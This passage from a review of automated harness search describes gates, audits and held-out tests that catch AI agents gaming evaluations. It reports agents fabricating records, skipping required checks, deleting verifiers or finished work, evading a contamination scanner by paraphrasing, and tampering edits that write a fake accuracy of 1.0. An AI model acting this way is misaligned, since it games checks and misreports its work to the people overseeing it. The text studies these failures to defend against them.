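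Gorinevski also notes that the defence assumes nobody has tampered with the kernel, the people who write the rules are trustworthy, and the test runner reports results accurately. In a search over agent designs, the assumption about the runner is the weakest, because the code under test might be able to change the runner. Running that code in a separate process, as the Lean system does, reduces the risk.

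A gate also has to keep working when someone tries to change its rules. In a sandbox, Gorinevski tried to remove 49 elements of a project one at a time, and the kernel blocked 32 of the attempts. It blocked all 11 attempts to remove a link between a requirement and the design, but none of the ten attempts to remove a rule, because the sandbox had not marked the rules as permanent. In a separate test, he added a rule marked as permanent, and the kernel rejected both a change that broke the rule and an attempt to delete the rule.

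With 238 rules, the kernel took about half a second to check the parts of the project that a change affected, and two to five seconds to complete a commit. Nidus can also test a new rule on earlier states of the project to show whether it would have blocked previously accepted work.

The evidence that the gate works is limited. It comes from one author and one organisation, and mostly from a system that governed its own construction. Gorinevski does not report how many records were fabricated after the change, to compare with the 78 before it. Still, the main idea, that an agent cannot forge a record it has no means of writing, does not depend on his data.

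### Making each edit predict its effects

*Agentic Harness Engineering*, by Lin and colleagues, puts a gate on a search in which an editing agent improves the harness of a coding agent that works in a terminal. The editing agent may write in only one folder. The run records, the logging code, the model settings and the evaluator (which the paper calls the verifier) are read-only. The editing agent therefore can't switch off the scoring, move to a stronger model, or alter the records that the gate relies on.

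Each edit needs an entry in a file called the change manifest. The entry names the kind of failure that the edit addresses, the files it changes, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. It also explains why the edit belongs in, say, a tool and not the system prompt. A round of the search then goes as follows:

1. The program runs the current harness twice on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.
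2. It compares the results with the previous round and checks each edit's predictions against the tasks that changed.
3. It reverts the edits that fail this check.
4. A second agent reads the logs and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
5. The editing agent reads the reports, makes new edits and writes a new manifest. It commits each edit separately so that the program can undo one without the others.

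An edit enters the harness provisionally and stays only if one round of test runs produces evidence for it. A harmful edit can spoil that round before the program removes it, which costs money but doesn't harm users.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's hand-built Codex harness scored 71.9%. With two runs per task, the gain is 13 more successes in 178 runs. The search also picked its best round using the same tasks that had guided its edits. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the new harness solved 75.6% and the starting harness 75.2%, though the new one used 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues did not run the search without the manifest, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the gate.

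They did measure the predictions. The figures in brackets show what random guesses would have achieved.

| Prediction | Predictions that came true | Actual changes that the agent predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The edit will fix this task | 33.7% (6.5%) | 51.4% (10.6%) |
| The edit may break this task | 11.8% (5.6%) | 11.1% (5.4%) |

The editing agent was about five times better than chance at predicting which tasks it would fix, but only about twice as good as chance at predicting which ones it would break. Over nine rounds it issued 43 warnings, of which five came true. Another 40 tasks got worse without a warning. A gate should therefore never treat a manifest that lists no risks as a reason to approve an edit. The program has to rerun all the tasks, including those the edit supposedly doesn't affect.

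Even a correct prediction is fairly weak evidence that an edit works. Suppose that a task succeeds half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With two runs per round, its measured success rate will still rise from one round to the next 31% of the time. If the program counts any rise as a fix, useless edits will often seem to work. More runs per task would help, but they would take proportionally more compute.

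The editing agent can also predict the same fixes for two edits. In one round, it added a written rule and changed the shell tool, and listed the same four tasks for both. When tasks on a shared list improve, the comparison can't show which edit caused the improvement.

The gate does not stop reward hacking either. If an edit exploited a fault in the evaluator, the tasks it was supposed to fix would be scored as fixed, and the program would confirm the edit. The instructions forbid the editing agent to work out the hidden tests from the run logs, but nothing beyond that text enforces the rule.

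### Checking that a quotation is real

In their search for secure-coding harnesses, Yu and colleagues check evidence before editing a design. A model with read-only access first diagnoses why the parent design failed. It must list one to three concrete failures, with the task, symptom and direct cause of each. The instructions rule out vague causes such as "the model made a mistake". The model must also cite and quote a file from the parent's own runs.

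An ordinary program then checks the citation. The file must be among that parent's records, and the quotation must be at least 24 characters long and match text in the file word for word, apart from spacing. The minimum length stops the model from quoting a word like "error", which probably appears in most logs. If the check fails, the model gets one more try, with a message that names the problem. If the second try fails too, the program discards the diagnosis and the edit goes ahead without it.

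This gate blocks the diagnosis but still allows the edit. This mild penalty is appropriate because every new design must still pass its tests and be scored. The gate prevents an invented error message from directing the search, and it requires only text matching, without any judgement.

A real quotation can still be irrelevant. If every run prints the same harmless timeout warning, a model can quote the warning exactly and blame it for a failure it didn't cause. The program could reject quotations that also occur in the logs of successful runs, but it might then reject evidence of a real cause that only sometimes leads to failure.

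### What a passed gate leaves open

Even when the test log is genuine, the tests are often too weak to show that the program works. The faulty `add` function subtracts, but it passes `assert add(5, 0) == 5` because 5 − 0 is also 5.

The problem is worse when the agent being judged writes the tests. A coder that wrongly thinks `add` should subtract can write `assert add(2, 3) == -1`, and the log will show a pass. A separate tester helps less if it reads the program first, as the Berkeley team's tester did, because it may take the expected results from the code. A hash like the one in Nidus reveals when a test has changed, but not whether it was poor from the start. Nidus also requires each delivered feature to list its test files, but an empty test file would satisfy that rule.

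The best remedy is fixed tests that the agents can neither read nor edit. Where agents must write their own tests, the gate can check them much as planted faults check a verifier. It changes one operation in the submitted program and rejects any test file that still passes. In the faulty `add`, it would change the minus to a plus. The empty test and the one that uses zero would still pass, so the gate would reject them. But the test that expects −1 would fail, so the gate would accept it, even though it is based on the coder's misunderstanding.

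Some records are true but irrelevant to the claim. Lin and colleagues describe two cases in which an agent passed its own check but failed the task.

In the first, the agent had to rebuild a database table from a damaged log file. It guessed the missing rows from a pattern in the others, confirmed that the result had 11 rows, and submitted it, but several rows contained wrong values.

In the second, the agent had to fit a statistical model by running a long simulation. It estimated the answers by another method, wrote them into the answer files and stopped the simulation before it finished. Its final check confirmed that the files existed and contained numbers. When the evaluator ran the agent's script, one value that should have been about 2.9 came out at roughly 10¹⁹.

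A gate that required only "a passed check" would have accepted both. For the simulation, a better gate would require a record showing that the script ran to the end and that the submitted numbers came from its output. The database is harder because the agent has no correct table to compare with, but the gate could at least require the agent to recover each row from the log file.

In automated search, too, a rule can reach the model without being followed. Seyoum and Mittur (2026), in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, evolved harnesses for finding the causes of bugs in chip designs at NVIDIA. Before interpreting a new design's score, they confirmed that its new rules appeared in the prompt the model received. This gate is sensible because a rule can sit in a file that the system never loads. But one rule told the agent to declare its search terms before searching,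 and in one run the agent left out the declaration and found the bug anyway, so that success was not evidence that the declaration helped.

### Rules in code and rules in prose

A written instruction works only if the model follows it. Gorinevski describes an agent that was designing circuits for an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure. The written procedure called for cheap checks, such as a simulation, before synthesis, the expensive step that turns the design into a circuit. The agent repeatedly skipped these checks, explaining, "I optimize for speed over correctness." Each failed synthesis run wasted $100–150 of cloud computing.

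Gorinevski replaced the written procedure with a sequence of gates. Each gate specifies the record it needs and the gates that must come before it. If the record of formal verification (a mathematical check of the design) is missing, the kernel rejects the delivery and reports the missing step. By delivery, however, the agent may have already paid for a failed synthesis run. To avoid that expense, a gate has to block the command that starts synthesis.

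Lin and colleagues compare the two kinds of rule more closely. One task was to write a program that renders an image. The agent produced a correct image and checked it, then deleted it while tidying up, so the evaluator found nothing. Both runs failed this way, although the prompt already advised against destroying finished work.

The search then changed the shell tool so that, after a successful final check, it recorded which files the check had used and blocked later commands that would delete them. In the next round, both runs succeeded. The agent issued the same cleanup command as before, but the tool blocked it. The search had also added a clearer written rule in that round, but the agent evidently did not follow it.

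The block had an override for legitimate resets. In a later task, the agent set up a working web server, then used the override to delete the page it was supposed to serve, reasoning that it should leave things clean for grading. The search then removed the override for finished files outside the temporary folder, and the task went from zero to two successes in two runs. A gate is little stronger than a written instruction if the agent can override it alone.

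Yu and colleagues had a similar problem. Their diagnosing model did not follow an instruction to read the harness's main files, so the program now pastes those files into the prompt.

Not all the evidence favours code. Lin and colleagues also added single parts of the evolved harness to the starting version, which had solved 69.7% of the tasks:

| Part added | Success rate |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 67.4% |
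| Middleware | 71.9% |
| Tools | 73.0% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% |

They conclude that general advice in prose carries over poorly. But the long-term memory, which helped more than the tools did, is also prose: 12 specific lessons about what went wrong in earlier runs. Whether guidance is specific or general may therefore matter as much as whether it is code or text. The differences are also small. If each version ran twice per task, the loss from the system prompt is about four runs in 178. An early set of eight written rules also apparently helped with the database task, which succeeded in one of two runs before the rules and in both runs from then on.

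Code is the better choice when a program can test the condition, as with a missing log or a deleted file, but it enforces only the condition it tests. The harnesses in Seyoum and Mittur's study acquired mechanisms that made the agent commit to an answer before it ran out of time. In the first of the two evolved harnesses they tested repeatedly, the number of completed attempts rose from 34 to 58 out of 60, but the number of correct ones rose only from 17 to 20.

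## Testing and auditing the selected design

Limits on editing, locked verifiers and evidence gates mostly block exploits that someone anticipated. The false 100% security score in the search by Yu and colleagues appeared with all of these protections switched on. A developer therefore also needs a check that plays no part in the search, such as testing the selected design on new tasks or inspecting the edits that produced it.

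Even when nothing has gone wrong, a selected design's score tends to be too high, because the search picks the highest-scoring design and some of that score is luck. In *Evo-Bench*, which tests how well language models improve harnesses, one search scored identical code three times, and the results differed by up to 2.2 points. Three measurements span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation was roughly 1.3 points. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good designs would then score about 1.9 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, too high.

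### Freezing a design and testing it once

*Evo-Bench* gives the search 160 tasks and keeps another 448 for the final test. They cover web research, office work and general agent jobs. The starting harness has little more than a tool for running shell commands. A search goes like this:

1. The editing model reads the scores, transcripts and expected answers for the 160 search tasks, then edits the harness.
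2. It requests an evaluation, and the program runs a read-only copy of the harness on those tasks.
3. It repeats the cycle up to 20 times, within 48 hours.
4. It chooses one version, which the program freezes.
5. The program runs the frozen version on the 448 held-out tasks. No result from this test goes back to the editing model.

Isolation keeps the answers away from the harness while it works, but web research needs internet access, and benchmark answers may be online. The program therefore scans the output of the web and shell tools for signs of known datasets and answer keys. A confirmed match sets that attempt's score to zero.

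A model can evade such a scanner by paraphrasing or encoding what it found, so a second check, based on OpenAI's Codex, reads the complete transcripts. Of nine editing models, only MiniMax M3 had runs that evaded the scanner. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result. Held-out tasks alone would not have exposed the lookups, because a looked-up answer is also correct on a held-out task.

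Step 4 was a weak point. One version from Qwen3.6-27B scored 49.7 on the search tasks, but a later edit added a faulty verifier that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. After repairs, the harness scored 45.4. The model attributed most of the drop to noise and froze the repaired version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated its best version (46.5) as an outlier without rerunning it, and froze one that scored 42.6. An ordinary program could choose better by rerunning the top few versions and freezing the one with the highest average, which would also reduce the effect of luck.

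The best editing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a set of hand-built harnesses. About 13 of the 16.6 points gained came from web research, where the starting harness had no search tool. Office tasks improved by only 3.2 points. Each search ran once, so the ranking of the editing models is uncertain, but the overall gain is much larger than the noise.

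A held-out score is hard to interpret without the starting design's score on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues used two held-out sets of 30 tasks, one with the same types of crash as the search tasks and one with unfamiliar types. The table shows the security scores on SecRepoBench.

| Harness | Search tasks | Held-out, familiar crashes | Held-out, unfamiliar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 56.7% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
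| Darwin Gödel Machine | 76.7% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Harmony Harness | 93.3% | 93.3% | 66.7% |

None of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on the 30 search tasks carried over to new tasks with the same types of crash. It scored 76.7% on the search tasks and 66.7% on the new ones, where the starting harness also scores 66.7%. Comparing the 66.7% with the starting harness's score on the search tasks would wrongly suggest that it kept half its gain. Its edits apparently fitted the search tasks themselves, and not just their types of crash.

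### Gains that do not carry over

Many published searches use the same benchmark to guide edits and to report the final result. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used separate tasks for each purpose. They ran Lin and colleagues' search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89-task command-line benchmark. The search used 45 tasks to guide its edits and ten to choose the best harness, which left 34 for the test.

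| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

When the search used all 89 tasks and its final score came from those same tasks, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With two runs per task, each model had 68 test runs, so the changes of +1.2 and −1.4 points amount to about one run each. Even with all three models pooled, the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points if the runs are independent, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 2 points. The choice of harness was also unreliable, since one task out of ten moves the selection score by up to 10 points. The search was shorter than the original, with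 five rounds instead of ten and one run per task instead of two.

Still, the result agrees with Lin and colleagues' own test on SWE-bench Verified, where their evolved harness gained only 0.4 points. A developer should not expect an improvement on the search tasks to appear on new ones.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the search did better than trying each task several times, because a search that runs every task in five rounds gets five chances to solve it. The five rounds together solved 79.0% of the tasks, while five attempts with the unchanged starting harness solved 82.0%. The single best evolved harness solved 69.7%.

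Repeated attempts are not always practical, though, because every new task needs several attempts and these figures depend on having correct tests to pick out the successful one. When the model had to choose among its own five attempts without tests, it solved 72.3%. Harness evolution without tests reached 67.4%, slightly below the starting harness.

The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long computer games whose rules the agent has to discover. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during play raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. Each game had its own harness, so this measures adaptation to one game and does not measure performance on new ones. This limitation doesn't matter if the harness will be used only for that game.

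The large held-out gains in *Evo-Bench* are consistent with the flat result on Terminal-Bench. A shell is enough for most terminal tasks but a poor tool for web research, so the search had more to add in *Evo-Bench*. *Evo-Bench* also ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses and dropped nearly all those on which harnesses that were better overall did not tend to score higher. Its gains are therefore probably larger than they would be on an unselected mix of tasks.

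Held-out tasks also become less useful each time a developer consults them. Suppose that a developer runs five searches, none of which improves anything, and tests each result on 34 tasks with two runs per task. At a success rate of 63%, the standard error of each result is at most

√(0.63 × 0.37/68) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 points. The best of five results is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, so reporting only the best could add up to 7 points by luck. The developer would need fresh tasks to measure the design fairly.

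### Screening edits for overfitting

A final test can reveal overfitting only after the search has used up its budget. Yu and colleagues therefore also screen each edit with an "overfitting gate". A judge model takes the edit and the diagnosis behind it, and returns a risk between 0 and 1 with a one-line reason. The program rejects the edit if the risk is above a threshold.

The judge doesn't see the logs of failed tasks. If it did, it could justify almost any edit as a sensible response to a real failure.

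To test the gate, Yu and colleagues took five real designs from earlier searches and made 15 altered copies of each. Eleven copies each contained one deliberate overfit, and four contained a harmless change that looks suspicious. These are some of the changes:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Overfit visible in the text | The code looks for certain task IDs and runs a special fix |
| Overfit in the structure | The number of retries is the one that scores best on the search tasks |
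| Overfit in the policy | The prompt assumes the mix of crash types found in the search tasks |
| Harmless control | A tool has the benchmark's name, but its code is general |

The judge reads every version three times, and the majority decides. For the third and fourth kinds, where a person could be wrong about the label, the researchers also measure

gap = gain on search tasks − gain on held-out tasks

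If an edit raises the score by 10 points on the search tasks and lowers it by 3 on the held-out tasks, the gap between the two changes is 13 points, which marks the edit as overfit. An edit that generalizes should have a gap near zero.

The published account describes the design and cost of this test but gives no detection rates, so the gate's accuracy is unknown. Yu and colleagues treat it as an inexpensive screen before held-out testing, because the deliberate overfits include only the kinds of overfitting they thought of.

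This procedure also has a small leak, because the gap is computed on the same held-out tasks that later test the final design. If a developer sets the gate's threshold from these results, the held-out tasks influence which edits the search keeps. A third set of tasks, used only for calibrating the gate, would avoid this.

### When held-out tasks share the evaluator's flaw

The difference between a selected design's score and its true quality has roughly three parts:

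score − quality = luck + fit to the search tasks + evaluator error

New tasks remove most of the first two parts. The evaluator error stays if the same evaluator grades the new tasks.

If Cemri and colleagues had given the Berkeley team of two coders 100 new programming tasks and counted MAST failures again, for example, the team would probably have scored about 0.5 again, for the same reason as before. To find the damage, they needed a different measurement, such as running the programs against fixed tests.

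*Evo-Bench* also has this limitation. One judge model, Qwen3.7-Plus, grades work from all five source benchmarks, in both the search set and the held-out set. The editing model sees feedback on the search tasks, so it could learn which wording the judge prefers and raise scores on both sets. The risk is probably greatest for office tasks, where the judge applies a rubric to longer work. The gain on those tasks was small, so there is little sign that this happened.

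A developer can check for evaluator error by grading the held-out work again with a different method, such as code execution, another judge model, or people who read a sample. If a design gains 20 points with the original judge but only 2 with the second, much of the gain may come from exploiting the first judge's errors. The second grader can also be wrong, so someone should read the cases where the two disagree.

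### Auditing the edits

An audit examines the edits themselves. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* defines harness tampering as an edit that breaks an integrity condition on how a search runs, scores, selects, records or passes on its designs. Its main example is a long, mostly harmless edit in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

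The audit examines all the edits from one iteration together and classifies each finding in two ways. The first is the part of the process that the edit affects:

- execution, which runs a design
- evaluation, which turns the results into a score
- selection, which decides what to keep
- recording, which stores versions and results
- propagation, which supplies designs, records or memory to later iterations

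The second is the obligation that the edit violates.

| Obligation | Condition that should hold |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the claim about its target |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it represents |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the required procedure |
| Access boundaries | Actions stay within the permitted files and resources |
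| Protected artifacts | Protected files and states remain intact |
| Provenance | Each item carries the right source, run and version |
| Completeness | Every required part is present |

The edit that saves 1.0 belongs to recording and violates representational fidelity.

This classification does not depend on what the model intended or whether the score went up, so a finding does not prove that the edit raised the score. A developer can check by undoing the edit and running the design again. The auditor also has to be given the rules. For example, it could report the deletion of the Berkeley team's tester as a completeness violation only if someone had stated that the team must have one.

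Nobody has reliable labels for real edits, so the researchers planted edits of their own. They took recorded changes from three systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each. The two edits in a pair are in the same place and appear to have the same purpose, but only one violates an obligation. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor that only recognised its writing style would flag them equally.

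Auditors then received the whole change and the original files, and had to find the tampered lines. The "difference" column is the share of tampered edits found minus the share of benign edits flagged, in percentage points. This is the same measure as the earlier verifier score.

| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged | Difference | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | 68.6 | $7.90 |
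| GPT 5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 6.2% | 72.8 | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | 77.4 | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | 74.8 | $169 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | 24.6 | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | 2.2 | $3.50 |

The trained Qwen model finds most of the tampering only because it flags nearly everything. Luna is a reasonable choice for the price, and the researchers used it to audit real systems. However, Luna belongs to the same model family as Sol, which wrote the planted edits. Sol may have written the kinds of edits that Luna detects most easily, so Luna could miss more real tampering than this test suggests.

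### Findings in five systems

The audit covered published runs of five systems, including ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), both mentioned earlier. HyperAgents evolves its search procedure along with the agents that do the tasks. AFlow searches over workflows built from a fixed set of operators. ScientistOne is an automated research system that doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents edit their workspaces and shared settings.

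| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings in the best design's lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | no lineage data |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the number of findings in the final best design, whether inherited from its ancestors or new, averaged over several runs. In HyperAgents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

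Limiting the audit to the selected design's lineage also makes it manageable for people. Someone deploying the best HyperAgents design from one run would read about five findings, instead of roughly 75 to 95 for the whole run. They would still miss whatever Luna missed. If a lineage contains three tampered edits and Luna has a 74.9% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 42% of the time.

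The kinds of finding differ between systems. Evaluation accounts for 59% of findings in HyperAgents, execution for 42% in ADAS (its largest group), and recording for 30% in the DGM. These percentages are less reliable than the totals because Luna often picked the wrong category. On the planted edits, it both found the tampering and named the right part of the process in only 40.2% of cases, and found it and named the right obligation in 46.0%.

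### How many findings could be false

Luna flags 6.3% of benign edits, which is a low rate for a single edit but not for an iteration with many. If an iteration contains ten benign edits and Luna's errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%

| Benign edits in the iteration | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 48% |
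| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 86% |

So Luna would flag nearly half of all clean iterations with ten edits. If one of the ten edits is tampered, Luna flags the iteration unless it misses that edit and also raises no false alarm about the other nine:

1 − 0.251 × 0.937⁹ ≈ 86%

These two figures allow a rough correction. Suppose every iteration has ten edits and a share q of iterations contains one tampered edit. The share of iterations that Luna flags is then 0.48 × (1 − q) + 0.86 × q. For the DGM's 63.1%, q is about 40%. The same calculation gives about 67% for HyperAgents and 96% for ADAS. The formula has no valid solution for AFlow, because its 18.3% is below the 48% false-alarm rate for ten edits. Either AFlow's iterations contain fewer edits or Luna makes fewer mistakes on them. With three benign edits per iteration, false flags alone could account for AFlow's rate.

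The 48% is probably too high for ordinary edits. The benign edits in the test are in places where tampering could occur, so they should be harder to judge than a reworded prompt, for example. Luna may also make several mistakes in one confusing iteration and none in the next, which would lower the share of clean iterations it flags.

The ADAS figures suggest that the findings have a common cause. If 1.12 findings per iteration fell at random, about a third of the iterations would have none, but only 15% did, and nearly every iteration had about one. The edits in ADAS may keep breaking the same rule, or Luna may keep flagging the same harmless feature of the ADAS code. Reading 20 of the findings would probably show which.

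The most important figure is the share of the 774 findings that a careful reader would confirm. The researchers inspected a sample by hand, but the paper's main text does not give that share. Until someone publishes it, the rates are a better measure of how much material needs review than of how much tampering occurred.

### Does a narrow search space reduce tampering?

AFlow's low rate fits the idea that limiting the search reduces tampering. A search that combines a fixed set of operators has fewer ways to alter scoring or records than one that rewrites its own code. AFlow's best designs also inherited few findings, and some had none.

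But the systems also differ in their tasks, models and run lengths. AFlow ran for at most 20 iterations, compared with 80 to 100 for HyperAgents and the DGM, so its designs had less time to accumulate findings. The best HyperAgents designs have about 17 times as many findings as AFlow's. The higher rate per iteration accounts for a factor of only about five, and longer lineages may well account for the remaining factor of about three. The rates per iteration are also hard to compare, because a system that makes smaller changes gives the auditor fewer edits to flag, rightly or wrongly.

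ADAS doesn't fit the simple argument that a small editable area helps. Its meta agent writes only one function, yet ADAS has the highest rate of all. That function can contain any code, so a small editable area may not help much if the language inside it is unrestricted. However, many of the ADAS findings may be false.

A proper test would run one system several times, keeping the model, tasks and number of iterations the same and changing only what the search may edit. People would then check the findings without knowing which version produced them.

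## Rejection, penalties and the cost of a narrower search

A developer who wants a verifier in every design still has to decide what the search should do with a design that lacks one. The search program can reject the design, repair it, take points off its score, or score the requirement separately. Let S(D) be the score of a design D, and v(D) be 0 if D meets the requirement and 1 if it doesn't.

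| Method | What the search maximises | What happens to two coders who score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | S(D), among designs with v(D) = 0 | They never get a score |
| Repair | S(r(D)), where r(D) is the repaired design | They get a verifier back, then a score |
| Penalty | S(D) − w × v(D) | They score 0.5 − w |
| Second objective | S(D) and Q(D), kept apart | They survive if no design beats them on both |

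In the last row, Q(D) measures how well a design meets the requirement, for example by the share of planted faults that the verifier catches.

Repair removes any gain from leaving out a check, because the team that gets scored always has one. The program must store the repaired design, or its records will pair one team's score with another team's code. A verifier added to the end of a team that wasn't built for it may have no agent to return failed work to. The editing model may also keep deleting the verifier, since its feedback doesn't discourage this.

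### How large a penalty has to be

In the Berkeley search, the starting team scored 0.136 and the two coders scored about 0.5. If the program had subtracted w points for a missing verifier, the deletion would still have paid whenever

0.5 − w > 0.136, or w < 0.364

| Penalty | Two coders' score | Gain over the starting team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.364 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.264 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.064 |
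| 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.036 |

A penalty of 0.4 would have been enough for these two scores, but a developer doesn't know them in advance. A judge that overlooked the missing check could give the two coders the maximum score of 1. The penalty has to exceed the whole range of the score (1 − 1/15, or about 0.93) to put every design without a verifier below every design with one. A penalty that large ranks designs much as rejection does, except that the violators still use up evaluations and can still become parents.

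The penalty must be even larger if the program sometimes misses the violation. If it detects a missing verifier in only half of the runs, the average penalty is w/2, so w must exceed 0.728 to outweigh the same gain.

The effect of a penalty also depends on when the search considers the deletion. Once a team with a verifier has reached 0.5, as one did in the constrained run, any penalty ranks the two coders below it. But the search could make the deletion early, when the alternative scored 0.136. If it accepts the deletion then, it goes on to build on teams with no verifier.

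The Berkeley score in fact already contained a penalty, because MAST counts missing verification as a failure. For the starting team, with its average of 6.33 failures, one more failure costs only

1/7.33 − 1/8.33 ≈ 0.016

An extra failure costs less when a team already has many, so the penalty was weakest at the start of the search.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, gives the same formula and warns that the search may find programs that score higher by ignoring a constraint, even after the penalty. It recommends a much larger penalty weight and, if that fails, a sentence in the problem description saying that any program that breaks the constraint is invalid, whatever its score. Like OpenEvolve's "must not change" list, that sentence is only an instruction to the editing model, so the evaluator has to enforce the rule as well. The page does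 recommend enforcement for dangerous code, with the evaluator checking the program for items such as `eval` and `os` and returning no score if it finds them.

Penalties work better for things people are willing to trade, such as cost. *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Hu, Trager and colleagues, 2026) describes a search called EvoMAS that scores a team by its judged performance minus β times its running cost. A team that costs twice as much may be worth having if it solves many more tasks, and β determines how many more it must solve.

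### Rejecting designs that exceed a budget

Rejection is simplest when a program can calculate the requirement before it runs the design. Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, used OpenEvolve to design parts of a processor. One was a prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it. Larger tables often help such a part predict better, so a search that scores only speed can buy speed with chip area. Their program handles this as follows:

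1. The editing model submits the new design with a list of the tables and buffers it needs.
2. A hardware model estimates area and power from the list. In the main experiments, the program rejects any design that exceeds the starting design by more than 30% on either.
3. A simulator runs the remaining designs on recorded workloads and counts how often they use each table, which allows a second check on power.
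4. A rejected design gets a negative score, and the reason for the rejection goes into later prompts.

Valid designs always have positive scores here, so the negative score works like a penalty large enough to rank a rejected design below every valid one. The explanation helps the editing model shrink an oversized table instead of guessing what went wrong. Rejecting a design before the simulation also saves compute, since each simulation covers 250 million instructions per workload.

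The best prefetcher for the processor's first-level cache ran 4.9% faster on one core than the strongest published design in the comparison, and used 8.3 KiB of storage compared with 6.5 KiB. Kypriotis and colleagues argue that without budgets the search could gain speed just by adding hardware. This is plausible, but they didn't report running a search without budgets, so the size of the effect is unknown. The area estimate also depends on a list that the editing model writes. If the model left out a table, the design would look smaller than it is, unless another check compared the list with the code.

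A budget does not reward the search for staying well below the limit. One design that evolved from Mockingjay, an established method for deciding what a cache should discard, grew 27%, from 33.1 to 42.1 KiB of storage, close to the 30% increase in area that the budget allowed. The search for a branch predictor was scored on speed per watt and prompted to produce a smaller design. It cut the predictor's area by 89% and its speed by 2.4%. The two parts do different jobs, but the contrast suggests that a developer who wants less of something should include it in the score as well as capping it.

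### Proving that a requirement always holds

The checks so far apply to a design's parts or to a sample of its runs. A developer may instead need a guarantee about every output. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, state the problem as

maximise the average reward on the training tasks, subject to Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)) for every input x

Here f is the agent program, Φ(x) means x is a valid input, and Ψ(x, f(x)) means the output f(x) is acceptable for x.

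One task is to annotate programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker that proves whether code meets its specification. Earlier agents cheated by altering the program to make it easier to prove. Ψ therefore requires the output to be readable Dafny that differs from the input only in its annotations.

Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will return, so SEVerA puts each call to a model inside a wrapper:

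1. The wrapper calls the model and checks its output against a written contract.
2. If the output fails, the wrapper calls the model again with the error, up to a fixed number of times.
3. If every attempt fails, it runs a fallback program that the checker has already proved will satisfy the contract.

The contract then holds no matter what the model returns, even if later training changes the model. The checker tries to prove from these contracts that the whole agent meets the requirement. If it cannot, the search discards the agent, and the planning model receives the part of the proof that failed.

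SEVerA thus rejects agents but repairs outputs. If a model must return a number y between l and u, the fallback is

min(max(l, y), u)

With limits of 0 and 1, an output of 1.4 becomes 1. For the annotation task, the fallback returns the original program unchanged.

Banerjee and colleagues report no violations on any of four kinds of task. With their agent's annotations, the checker verified 97.0% of the programs in one benchmark, compared with 86.9% for the best rival. The rivals differ in more than the proof, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the proof.

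Requiring proof can also rule out good designs along with bad ones. In another task, the agent had to recover a formula from noisy data. The developers knew that the answer was at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x above 1. The checker rejected the candidate a × x + b, with a and b anywhere between 0 and 1, because a = b = 0 gives 0 everywhere and breaks both bounds. Some settings were acceptable, such as a = b = 1, which gives x + 1 and satisfies both bounds. The search lost these too because the proof had to hold for every allowed a and b. This did no harm here, as the true formula was √(1.23x) and a later candidate recovered it almost exactly.

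An agent can also satisfy its contract by using the fallback every time. An annotation agent that did this would return every program unchanged, which is compliant but useless, so the reward still matters. The guarantee also depends on the checking functions and on the developers' statements about them, which SEVerA takes as given.

For the Berkeley team, a developer could try to prove that the system releases a program only if it has passed a fixed set of tests, and otherwise returns "no answer". That requirement doesn't include a reviewer, so the search could choose any team that satisfies it. A proof of this kind couldn't establish that a reviewer had read the code carefully.

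### Making the requirement a second objective

Yu and colleagues argue against hard limits for qualities such as security. Their search for secure-coding harnesses scores functionality and security separately and combines them with this formula, where lower is better:

g(D) = the largest value of λⱼ × (zⱼ − fⱼ(D)) over the objectives j

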